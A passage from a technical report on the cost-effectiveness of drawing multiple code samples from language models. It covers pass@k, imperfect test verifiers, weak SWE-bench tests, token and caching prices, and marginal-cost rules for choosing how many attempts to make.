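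This happens for the same reason that the pass@k curve flattens. Easy tasks tend to be solved early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where the model writes many more wrong programs that could pass the tests.

A third attempt can lower the expected value, as in this example using the rates that Stroebl and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Of 100 tasks, 58 are easy and 42 are hard. The model writes a correct program on 87% of attempts at an easy task and 13% of attempts at a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The user accepts the first program that passes and tries again only after the tests reject one.

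| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

If an accepted bug does as much harm as a working program does good, net value rises from about 45 points after one attempt to 47 after two, then falls to 46 after three. It falls because almost all the tasks still open at the third attempt are hard, and on a hard task the model produces an accepted wrong program 22% of the time and a correct one only 13%.

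Pass@k measured with the original tests would rise from 67% to 88% over the three attempts, but it would not show that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew from 16% to 24%.

### How better tests change the answer

The example supports the view that the limit comes from the tests rather than from sampling. The next table gives the best number of attempts when the tests reject 75% of wrong programs, as above, and when they reject 95%. "No limit" means that every further attempt has a positive expected value when computing is free.

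| Cost of an accepted bug (a working program is worth 1) | Tests reject 75% | Tests reject 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 2 | no limit |
| 2 | 1 | no limit |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

Iyengar gives an exact formula for one task. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct sample and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that a sample is both correct and accepted is a = τp, and the chance that the verifier accepts it at all is s = a + f(1 − p). After N samples, the chance of delivering a correct program is

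$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

As N grows, the chance that the chosen program is correct approaches a/s, the share of accepted programs that are correct. For a hard task in the example, this ceiling is 0.13/0.3475, or 37%, with the weaker tests and 75% with the stronger ones. With a perfect verifier, it would be 100%. This limit applies even when the model eventually writes a correct program for every task, so it is separate from the blind spots that cap pass@k.

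Iyengar also shows that false positives matter little when N is small and the tests are good. If the tests accept every correct program and a fraction f of wrong ones, the success rate is at most N times f lower than with a perfect verifier. With three attempts and tests that accept 1% of wrong programs, the loss is at most three percentage points.

HumanEval's weak tests were concentrated in certain tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that on 70 of the 150 tasks they analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and these tasks accounted for much of the effect. A team that can find the poorly tested parts of its own code can improve the tests there first or draw fewer samples.

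A user can also do better than taking the first program that passes by comparing several accepted candidates, either by running them or by having a model read them. If the verifier gives a score, the user can pick the top scorer. Iyengar shows that the final success rate then depends on how reliable the highest scores are, instead of on the average accepted program. Whether this helps depends on the verifier, since it may give its highest scores to the most convincing incorrect programs.

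Switching to a stronger model can raise the success rate beyond what more samples from a weaker one can reach. Stroebl and colleagues found that for several weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. They also found that among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar found that a wrong program from a stronger model is more likely to pass the tests than a wrong program from a weaker one. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs.

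Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate how much harm an accepted bug does in practice. The harm is small if a developer reviews every patch carefully and large if a security flaw reaches users. They also tested old models and checked programs with human-written tests. Tests written by a model may reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

### Weak tests in repository benchmarks

Tests for whole repositories also let wrong patches through. A project's developers usually write them to check one particular fix, so they may miss errors in other attempts at the same bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) studied patches from three leading tools on SWE-bench Verified. It used PatchDiff, which generates tests on which two patches behave differently, and found incorrect patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

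In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. They had a language model write new tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. They then had a model write deliberately faulty versions of the official fix that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch them. They strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. On one Django task, 25 patches passed the original tests but failed when a database password was not stored as text. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for a similar share of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

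These figures may overstate the errors, because a test written by a model can require behaviour that the bug report never mentioned and so reject an acceptable patch. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting tests that were too closely tied to the official fix and loosening tests that rejected alternative versions they judged correct.

If one passing patch in five is wrong, 100 passing patches contain about 80 good ones and 20 bad ones. If each accepted bug does four times as much harm as a good patch does good, the benefit and harm nearly cancel out, even with leading agents of that time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used the same benchmark's original tests, so their single-run, selected and oracle scores probably all include some wrong patches. The oracle score probably includes the most, because eight attempts give a wrong patch more chances to pass.

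*SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 82,579 patches for testing the verifiers themselves. They cover 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with 27,749 labeled correct and 54,830 labeled incorrect. A good test suite should accept the first group and reject the second. But the labels come from the official tests of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks, so a wrong patch that passed those tests is labeled correct, and a stricter suite that rejects it would lose points.

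## What an extra candidate costs

A user who draws k candidates pays some costs once and others again for every candidate. The cost of choosing among them can grow faster than k. The total is

$$C(k) = A + k\,(g + t) + S(k) + R(k)$$

Here A is the price of whatever the candidates share, such as a prompt that the provider charges for only once. Each candidate adds g for its own tokens and t for running tests on it. S(k) is the price of selecting one candidate, and R(k) is the cost of a developer's review time. Users also spend time waiting.

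### Several answers to one prompt

Providers charge by the token, and output usually costs about five times as much as input. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at the same prices. Output includes reasoning tokens.

Some interfaces return several answers to a single request. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* says that a user who requests several candidates pays for the output of all of them but for the input only once. The feature is still in preview. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a similar setting, n, but says that newer models reject any request that includes it. OpenAI left n out of its newer Responses API, which returns one answer per request. A developer who wants five answers from a current OpenAI model therefore has to send the prompt five times.

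Prefix caching, also called prompt caching, avoids most of that expense because providers charge less for text they have already processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store a prompt for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to reuse it, a twentieth of the normal input price. OpenAI does not cache prompts of fewer than 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a developer wants a short function that has to fit into an existing file. The prompt, which contains the file, has 6,000 tokens, and each answer has 500, including a little reasoning. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the costs are:

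| Item | First sample | Each further sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | $0.0600 | $0.0024 |
| Writing the answer | $0.0200 | $0.0200 |
| Total | $0.0800 | $0.0224 |

With caching, the second sample costs 28% as much as the first, and five samples cost $0.17 instead of $0.34. The developer has to wait for the provider to process the first request before sending the others. If all five are sent at once, the prompt may not be cached yet, and each request would then cost $0.08.

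Further samples are much cheaper than the first only when the prompt is long and the answer is short. A 300-token prompt is too short to cache, so every sample costs $0.0224. If the model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens for each answer to the 6,000-token prompt, the first sample costs $0.28 and each further one $0.22, or 79% as much.

Testing short functions is also cheap. OpenAI charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session in a small container, an isolated environment for running code. If five candidates share a session, testing adds less than a cent to the cost of each.

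### Why a second agent run saves almost nothing

An agent calls the model many times, and every call includes the whole conversation so far. Take a run of 40 calls that begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and bug report. At each call, the model writes 500 tokens, and the command it runs returns another 1,500. Over the whole run, the model reads 1.96 million tokens, of which only 88,000 are new. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the run costs:

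| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing new input | 88,000 | $0.88 |
| Rereading cached input | 1,872,000 | $0.75 |
| Writing output | 20,000 | $0.80 |
| Total | | $2.43 |

Without caching, the run would cost about $16.50. Caching saves hardly anything between runs, though, because a second run shares only the opening 10,000 tokens with the first. The agent's first sampled command will probably differ, and the provider can't reuse its earlier work after the two conversations diverge. The shared opening saves less than 10 cents, so the second run costs $2.33, or 96% as much as the first.

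Cached input can still make up a large part of the bill. According to Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, storing input costs the same with Claude Fable 5.2 as with GPT-6.2 Astra, but reusing it costs half as much with Fable, at $0.20 per million tokens. With the same token counts, the run would cost $2.05 with Fable. Real runs can be much longer. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a single agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting read a median of 55 million cached tokens while building one web application.

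Each run also needs its own container, since runs that share files can affect each other. A container with 4 GB of memory costs $0.12 per 20 minutes at OpenAI's prices, so a 40-minute run adds $0.24, about a tenth of the model's cost in the example.

### Waiting and reviewing

Generating candidates in parallel takes as long as the slowest one. If three agent runs take 20, 25 and 45 minutes, the user waits 45 minutes for all three in parallel and 90 minutes if they run one after another. In sequence, though, the user can stop after a success.

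The price of a candidate also depends on how soon the user needs it. For its fastest GPT-6.2 Astra service, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times the standard rate after that. It discounts eligible background requests to the same model by 40% if the user can wait up to eight hours, so five candidates cost as much as three at the standard rate.

The developer's time can easily cost more than the model. If that time costs $90 an hour and reading a patch takes ten minutes, each reading costs $15, more than six runs of the agent in the example. If a selector picks one patch, the developer reads only that patch, however many runs there were. Without a selector, the developer reads patches until one is acceptable or none are left. If half of all patches are good and there are three candidates, that takes 1.75 readings on average, or about $26, compared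 with about $7 for the three runs.

### When choosing costs more than generating

A user with a fixed test suite runs it once per candidate, so k candidates need k test runs. The number grows faster when the model also writes the tests. Each round then produces one program and one test suite, and selection rules like those that Menet and colleagues compared need the result of every program on every suite, so k rounds need k² runs. The tenth round alone adds 19 runs, because the new program has to run on all ten suites and the new suite has to run on the nine earlier programs. That brings the total to 100.

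Menet and colleagues timed the writing and testing of programs for 143 quantum programming tasks, with ten rounds per task, and repeated the experiment five times. On one machine with eight graphics processors and a 64-core CPU, the Qwen3 model took 12 hours and 42 minutes to write all the programs and tests. Running every program on every suite took 21 hours and 32 minutes. That is about 6.4 seconds per round of writing and 1.1 seconds per test run. At these speeds, testing takes longer than writing with six or more rounds, and with twenty rounds it would take more than three times as long.

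The hours don't translate directly into dollars, though, because generation uses expensive graphics processors while running the tests needs only a CPU, so a team could move the tests to a cheaper machine. Drawing fewer candidates helps more, because halving the number of rounds cuts the test runs to a quarter. Menet and colleagues therefore recommend the graded selection rules, which need fewer programs and suites to give a useful signal.

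The number of pairwise comparisons by a language model grows in the same way. Eight candidates form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120. A judge that sees every pair in both orders, as in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector, needs at least 56 calls for eight candidates and 240 for sixteen. Whether these calls cost more than generating the candidates depends on the cost of each candidate. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the judge, comparing two patches takes 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens and costs $0.08, while comparing two short functions takes 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens and costs $0.032.

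| Candidates | Generating them | Comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 short functions | $0.17 | $0.64 |
| 8 agent patches | $18.76 | $4.48 |
| 16 agent patches | $37.42 | $19.20 |

For short functions, using a judge to compare candidates costs almost four times as much as generating them, so it makes sense only where tests can't decide. For agent patches, judging adds about a quarter to the generation cost with eight candidates and about half with sixteen, and it would cost more than generation at 31.

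A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons for eight candidates, which lowers the cost of comparison from $4.48 for all pairs to $1.12. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' tests, it solved slightly fewer tasks than comparing all pairs. Dropping weak candidates first also lowers the cost, because it removes every pair that includes them. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it may be a worse judge.

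### More samples or a larger model

The money for extra samples could instead pay for one attempt by a stronger model. Brown and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for every model:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
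| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved more issues than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for less than a third of the money. But its 29.6% is an oracle score. It solved 15.9% in one attempt, so a selector would have to recover 59% of the gain from the extra attempts to match GPT-4o, and 79% to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few of the patch selectors in the previous section did that well, and selection would also add to the cost.

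The models' prices reflect business decisions as well as computing costs, so Brown and colleagues also compared two Llama 3 models by the number of arithmetic operations. With the same amount of computing, the model with 8 billion parameters always solved more mathematics problems than the one with 70 billion. On programming contest problems, the larger model almost always did better, because ten times as many attempts don't make up for a small model's very low chance of solving a problem.

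Hassid and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on programming tasks with the Code Llama family. The 70-billion-parameter model needed 10 times as many operations and 14 times as much time as the 7-billion one. On two sets of short functions, the 7- and 13-billion models beat the larger ones at every budget, by 5 to 15 points when the budget was small. On the APPS contest problems, the 13-billion model did best at almost every budget, but the 7-billion model fell slightly behind at larger budgets.

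All these results used unit tests to pick the correct program. Hassid and colleagues also tried selecting without tests, by ranking the 7-billion-parameter model's programs by the probability a model assigned them. Ranking did better than a single sample from the small model, but worse than spending the same budget on a single answer from a larger model at temperature 0.

Current results support part of the 2024 finding. On CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved more tasks in four attempts than the strongest agent solved in one. The four attempts save money only if each costs less than a quarter as much as the strongest agent's attempt, which is plausible at current list prices. OpenAI charges 80 times as much per token for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna. In 2024, a GPT-4o attempt cost 18 times as much as a DeepSeek attempt. A weaker model may lose part of this price advantage by taking more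 steps or reasoning longer.

A good selector is still necessary. On CWE-bench, it would have to recover 59% of DeepSeek's gain to match a single run of Claude Opus 5.5. The 2024 result therefore probably still holds for users with a reliable verifier, but a single run of the stronger model is the safer choice for everyone else.

### Repairing a failed attempt

Instead of drawing a new sample, a user can show the model its failed program with the test results and ask for a correction. The model rereads the earlier rounds each time, so the input grows. In Menet and colleagues' experiments with ten rounds, the model processed 119 million tokens but wrote only 17 million of them. If output costs five times as much per token as input and no input is cached, reading the other 102 million costs more than writing the 17 million. Repair rounds also have to run one after another, while independent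 samples can run at the same time.

Repair can still be a much better use of compute than independent sampling. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by ten rounds of repair and by ten independent samples from the same Qwen3 model, where the official tests are used to choose the best independent sample.

| Tasks | Ten independent samples (pass@10) | Repair with official tests | Repair with the model's own tests |
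|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 46.4 | 63.8 | 33.1 |
| Qiskit | 67.8 | 72.3 | 56.2 |
| LeetCode | 28.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

With the official tests, repair beats independent sampling on all three sets. During repair, the model sees test reports that show what the tests expect, which it doesn't see when it draws a fresh sample. This comparison is relevant to a developer who already has a failing test and wants code that passes it. It is less relevant to one whose tests cover only part of what the code should do, since the model may correct only what the tests check.

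Ten rounds of repair using the model's own tests raised its LeetCode score from 24.7% to 72.1% but did not change its score on BigCodeBenchHard, where the requests are less precise. On the Qiskit tasks, repair solved 56.2%. Using the model's own tests to pick one program from the repair rounds solved 60.8%, and using them to pick one of ten independently drawn programs solved 63.2%. Menet and colleagues found that two other open models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, gained almost nothing from repair with their own tests, which were of lower quality.

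An agent already repairs its work during a run, so the choice is between letting it continue and starting again. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested an option in between on three hard tasks in which an agent rebuilds a whole program. After 8 to 12 hours, they either let a single agent continue its conversation or cleared the conversation every three hours and let the agent carry on from the existing code. The agent with the cleared conversation was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks with two models), but the final scores were close in five. In the sixth, the agent that kept its conversation spent an hour checking a single feature, and after six hours it still passed the same tests as before.

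### More reasoning or a team of agents

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. Another way to spend more is to use a team, in which a lead agent gives parts of the task to other agents, called subagents, and combines their work. Vals AI tested both in October 2026 on 50 web applications that agents had to build from a product description. It ran each setup once and scored it by the average share of an application's tests that passed.

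| Model and effort | Single agent | Cost per app | Team | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the only statistically significant gain was 7.3 points, for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Raising Sol to maximum effort instead gained 11.4 points but cost more than the team. The team gained 3.9 points per extra dollar, compared with 3.2 for maximum effort. For the price of one run at maximum effort, a developer could draw four at medium effort, but the four would be the better purchase only if the developer could pick an application that scored at least 11 points above the average.

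On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve significantly with more effort or a team, although maximum effort cost almost six times as much as medium. One run of Opus at medium effort scored about as well as a team of Sol agents at maximum effort and cost less than half as much. Three single runs of Sol at medium effort would cost $3.66, slightly less than the one Opus run, but a single Sol run scores 14 points lower.

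A team doesn't always save time either. Sol's team at maximum effort finished in 28 minutes, compared with 38 for the single agent. Opus's team at maximum effort took 174 minutes, compared with 75, because its lead sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

Lyu and colleagues found a similarly poor return on 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks for building whole programs. Subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by about 1 to 5 percentage points but multiplied the cost by between 2.6 and 3.8. Given the same budget as the team, a single agent did as well or better. When the subagents used a cheaper model, the team scored lower than the single agent and still cost more.

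Their figures also allow a rough comparison with drawing a second sample. On ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent rebuilds a program it can run without seeing the code, two runs of the same setup with GPT-5.6 Sol differed by about 7 points on average on the same task. The better of two runs therefore scores about 3.5 points above the average run. Two runs cost $11.38, while the team cost $18.32 and gained 1.2 points. A second run is the better purchase if the user can tell which program is better. Users can do this on ProgramBench by comparing both programs' output with the original's, but often can't elsewhere.

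Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where they added 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol at nearly four times the cost. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the single agent stopped checking its work too early, so they added an instruction to its prompt to try every feature of the original program before writing code and to check the recorded behaviour before finishing. This added 6.7 points on average and raised the cost by only half, but the median gain was just 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same instruction slightly lowered the score and subagents added only 2.8 points, probably because the newer model already works longer before it stops.

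## Setting the number of samples

An extra sample costs about as much as the one before it but solves fewer new tasks, so each additional solved task costs more. A team should keep adding samples until the next solved task would cost more than it is worth.

### The marginal-cost rule

The rule applies when the goal is to deliver working programs, not to measure the best a model can do or its average score.

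A team can set its count in six steps:

1. State the purpose, and say how the team will tell a working sample from a broken one.
2. Draw a pilot pool by running several attempts on each of some randomly chosen tasks.
3. Estimate pass@k for each k with the pool formula, and subtract each value from the next to get the marginal gains.
4. Divide the cost of each added sample by its marginal gain, which gives the price of one more solved task.
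5. Find the last sample whose price is no higher than the value of a solved task.
6. Fix that count before the main run.

A team that tries several sample counts on the main tasks and reports the best will tend to report one that did well partly by luck.

Let Q(k) be pass@k, and let B(k) be the average spending per task when each task may have up to k attempts. The price of an additional solved task at attempt k is

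$$M_k = \frac{B(k) - B(k-1)}{Q(k) - Q(k-1)}$$

with B(0) = Q(0) = 0. If a solved task is worth v, attempt k pays for itself when M_k is at most v. With a fixed count, every task gets k samples, so the numerator is simply c, the cost of one sample. A team that stops on success samples a task again only while no candidate has passed the verifier. The numerator is then c(1 − Q(k−1)), because only the unsolved tasks get another attempt.

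Huang (2026) showed in *The Retry Tax* that, under stop on success, M_k equals c divided by the average success rate of the tasks that reach attempt k. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half a rate of 0.1. The first attempt solves half of them, at a cost of 2c per solved task. Nine tenths of the remaining tasks are hard, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time and the cost per solved task rises to 5.6c. If all tasks had a success rate of 0.5, this cost would stay at 2c for every attempt, and a team willing to pay for one attempt should keep trying until it succeeds. A limit is therefore worthwhile because tasks differ in difficulty.

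Huang then applied the rule to recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with GPT-5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Average spending per task | Average cost per solved task | Price of an additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
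| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The limit on attempts should depend on the cost of each additional solved task, not the average cost per solved task. For a team that values a solved task at $5, the right limit is two attempts. With four attempts, the average cost is only $1.32 per solved task, but the fourth attempt costs $10.14 for each additional task it solves. Retries also cost slightly more than first attempts, about $0.48 against $0.42, because the tasks that remain tend to take the agent longer.

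When every attempt costs the same, the cost per additional success never falls from one attempt to the next, so a team can stop at the first attempt where it is too high. Recorded costs vary, so an expensive attempt can come before a cheaper one. It is then safer to calculate v·Q(k) − B(k) for every count k in the pool and choose the k with the largest value.

### A worked example with 300 issues

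Li and colleagues' five attempts at each of 300 repository issues can serve as pilot data. If every issue gets the same number of attempts and each attempt counts as one unit of generation cost, one more attempt per issue adds 300 units. Dividing 300 by the number of newly solved issues gives the generation cost per additional solved issue.

| Attempt | Newly solved issues | Price with a fixed count | Runs needed with stop on success | Price with stop on success |
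|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4 | 5.1 | 300.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 22.9 | 241.6 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 37.5 | 228.5 | 28.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 58.8 | 220.5 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 88.2 | 215.4 | 63.4 |

The best number of samples depends on the value of a solved issue. The last column is for a team with no verifier. Its selector recovers half of the gain from extra samples, which doubles every price after the first.

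| Value of a solved issue | Fixed count, perfect choice | Stop on success | Fixed count, selector recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 units | 4 | 4 | 2 |

At about $2.33 for the agent run with GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 units are worth about half an hour of a developer's time at $90 an hour, and 60 units about an hour and a half. A cheaper model makes each unit smaller, so the same half hour would justify more attempts.

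Near the best count, one attempt more or fewer changes the net value only slightly. At a value of 60 units, a fixed count of four attempts per issue yields a net value of 3,876 units, and three attempts yield 3,870. At 40 units, three attempts yield 2,280 and two yield 2,260. A team that can't decide between two neighbouring counts can choose the smaller one to save waiting and reviewing time.

The unit cost has to include everything that another candidate adds. If a model compares all pairs of patches, the eighth agent patch in the earlier cost example costs $1.12 for comparisons on top of $2.33 for generation. If the verifier accepts wrong patches, the team should also subtract the harm those patches do from the gain. The net gain of a later attempt can then be negative.

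The price of the last attempt in any pool is the least certain. In a pool of five, the fifth attempt solves a new issue only when exactly one attempt succeeds and that success comes last, which happens in a fifth of the possible orders. The 3.4 newly solved issues therefore come from 17 issues. Chance could easily have made that 13 or 21, which would put the price with stop on success anywhere from 51 to 83 units. A pilot of 50 issues would contain about three such issues, too few to give a useful estimate for the fifth attempt. The pilot pool should therefore hold more attempts per task than the largest count the team is considering. Huang had the same problem with a benchmark of conversational agents, where some random resamplings of the tasks contained no task with exactly one success, which left the price of the fourth attempt undefined.

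### What stopping early requires

With three attempts, stop on success needs 770 runs on Li and colleagues' issues instead of 900, a saving of 14%. The saving is small because the model fails on about 80% of the issues at its first attempt and so needs a second run on them. The saving is much larger with a stronger agent. For OpenHands with GPT-5, the second attempt costs $3.02 per additional solved task with stop on success, compared with about $6.50 with a fixed count.

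These savings require a reliable verifier at run time. Both examples use the benchmark's hidden tests to decide when to stop, and a developer fixing a real bug doesn't have those tests. If the available tests accept a wrong patch, the agent stops, and the team misses any correct patch that another run might have produced. If the tests reject a correct patch, the team pays for more runs. Without a reliable verifier, a team should draw a fixed number of samples and choose among them.

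Stopping early also means running attempts one after another, so a developer with one urgent bug may prefer to pay for three parallel runs.

Some verifiers give each candidate a score instead of a verdict. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem, in which a person opens boxes one at a time, pays for each and keeps the best prize. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the solution to language models. The rule is to stop as soon as a candidate's score exceeds a threshold τ, at which the expected improvement from one more sample equals its cost:

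$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s - \tau,\, 0)\right] = c$$

Here s is the score of the next sample. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a sample costs 0.02 on the same scale, τ is 0.8. A sample scores above 0.8 one time in five, so the team draws five samples on average and gets an average final score of 0.9. Drawing a fixed number and keeping the best would take nine samples to reach the same average. In practice the team doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance and has to estimate it from samples.

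*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) finds that when scores are evenly spread, drawing one sample at a time matches the quality of the best of N samples while saving a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) of them. This is 44% for N = 8 and never more than half. The paper studies drawing in two stages, which can't save more samples but requires fewer waits.

### A formula for the best count

When the unsolved share of tasks follows a power law, A·k^(−b), there is a formula for the best fixed count. With k samples, the net value per task is

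$$U(k) = v\left(1 - A k^{-b}\right) - ck$$

The first term grows ever more slowly with k, while the cost grows steadily. The net value peaks where an extra sample gains exactly as much as it costs:

$$vAb\,k^{-b-1} = c$$

Solving for k gives

$$k^* = \left(\frac{vAb}{c}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

Only the ratio of v to c matters, so doubling the value of a solved task has the same effect as halving the price of a sample. The calculations in *BEACON* (2025), which presents a statistical method for deciding when to stop sampling, show the same pattern. Net value rises and then falls as samples are added, and it peaks at fewer samples when each one costs more.

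The exponent is below 1, so the best count always rises more slowly than the value of a solved task. How much more slowly depends on b:

| b | Best count when v doubles | Best count when v grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | × 1.90 | × 8.4 |
| 0.35 | × 1.67 | × 5.5 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 3.2 |
| 2 | × 1.26 | × 2.2 |

When b is large, extra samples soon solve most of the remaining problems, so even a much higher value justifies only a few more samples. When b is small, the unsolved share shrinks slowly and each sample adds almost as much as the one before, so the best count rises almost in proportion to the value.

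Li and colleagues' series is of the second kind. Fitting a power law to its five points gives A = 0.81 and b = 0.08. At values of 20, 40 and 60 units, the formula gives best counts of 1.3, 2.5 and 3.6, which round to the 1, 3 and 4 in the table. At 200 units it gives 11, but that is a guess, because nobody knows how many of the issues still unsolved after five attempts the model can solve at all.

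With stop on success, the formula becomes simpler. After k attempts, the next one solves a share of about b/k of the remaining tasks, and each attempt costs c. The best limit is therefore

$$k^* = \frac{vb}{c}$$

and it rises in direct proportion to the value. The factor A drops out because a task that is already solved costs nothing more. With b = 0.08, each further attempt needs a value about 12 units higher. The fitted curve puts the price of attempts two to five at 18, 31, 43 and 55 units, compared with 18.4, 28.6, 43.2 and 63.4 in the data, so it is good up to the fourth attempt and probably too optimistic about the fifth.

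### Spreading a budget over many tasks

Many teams have a fixed budget and a long list of tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) measures success in this situation by coverage@cost, the expected number of different problems solved after a given total number of attempts (or tokens, or dollars). Unlike pass@k, which gives every problem the same number of attempts, coverage@cost also depends on the order in which the team makes its attempts.

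The comparison order is solve-to-completion, in which the model works on one problem until it succeeds, then starts the next. In an example with eight problems and 120 attempts, the model solves the first two problems and spends the rest of the budget on a very hard third. If the unsolved share follows a power law with b below 1, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite, and coverage grows only as the budget to the power b.

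An alternative, Reset-and-Discard, tries every problem once, drops those the verifier accepts, and repeats with the rest. It doesn't require knowing in advance which problems are hard.

Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per visit is the best choice, whatever the mix of difficulties. If the model makes up to τ attempts at each visit to a problem, then in a very large collection the number of problems solved per attempt is

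$$\frac{\text{pass@}\tau}{\sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1}\left(1 - \text{pass@}j\right)}$$

where pass@0 is 0. The denominator is the average number of attempts the model actually makes per visit. In Huang's mixture of easy and hard tasks, one attempt per visit solves 0.5 problems per attempt, while two attempts solve 0.59 problems in 1.5 attempts, or 0.39 per attempt. The second attempt at a visit always goes to a problem that has just failed, and such problems are harder on average than fresh ones. The advantage disappears only if every problem is equally hard.

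A test on HumanEval ran three models 100 times on each problem and replayed the recorded results in Reset-and-Discard order and in solve-to-completion order. Reset-and-Discard solved more problems in the same number of attempts with all three models. With it, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters needed fewer attempts than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters until it had solved about 90% of the problems, and it cost less in dollars throughout. But the larger model used solve-to-completion, so part of the smaller model's lead comes from the better order.

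Solve-to-completion is also a weak baseline for Reset-and-Discard, since few developers would let an agent retry a single bug without limit. Limiting the attempts per bug removes most of the difference between the two methods. If the budget covers three complete rounds, Reset-and-Discard makes exactly the same attempts as stopping on success with a limit of three per bug, but in a different order.

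The order of attempts matters when the budget runs out before every issue is finished. Suppose a team can afford 700 runs on Li and colleagues' 300 issues. If it took the issues one at a time, with up to three attempts each and stopping on success, it would reach about 273 issues and solve 72. Two attempts on every issue and a third on 100 of them would solve 74. Working in rounds, trying every issue once and then retrying only the unsolved ones, would solve 77. The team also doesn't have to choose the number of attempts in advance, because it can stop when solving another issue would cost more than it is worth.

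The number of attempts per solved problem in a round is the number of problems attempted divided by the number solved. Meir and colleagues show that, for a common family of difficulty distributions, this ratio rises linearly from round to round with a slope of 1/b. For the small Llama model on HumanEval, it rose by about three attempts per round, which implied an exponent of 0.34, the same as a direct fit to the pass@k curve at large k. On Li and colleagues' issues, it rises by about 14 attempts per round, which implies an exponent of 0.07, close to the 0.08 from the fit.

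The method relies on the verifier as much as stop on success does, since a wrong program that passes takes its problem off the list for good. Meir and colleagues prove that working in rounds still beats the other orders with an imperfect verifier, as long as the rates at which it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones add up to less than 1. That condition is weak, but the result concerns only the order of the attempts and doesn't guarantee that the accepted programs are correct.

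### Choosing what to sample next

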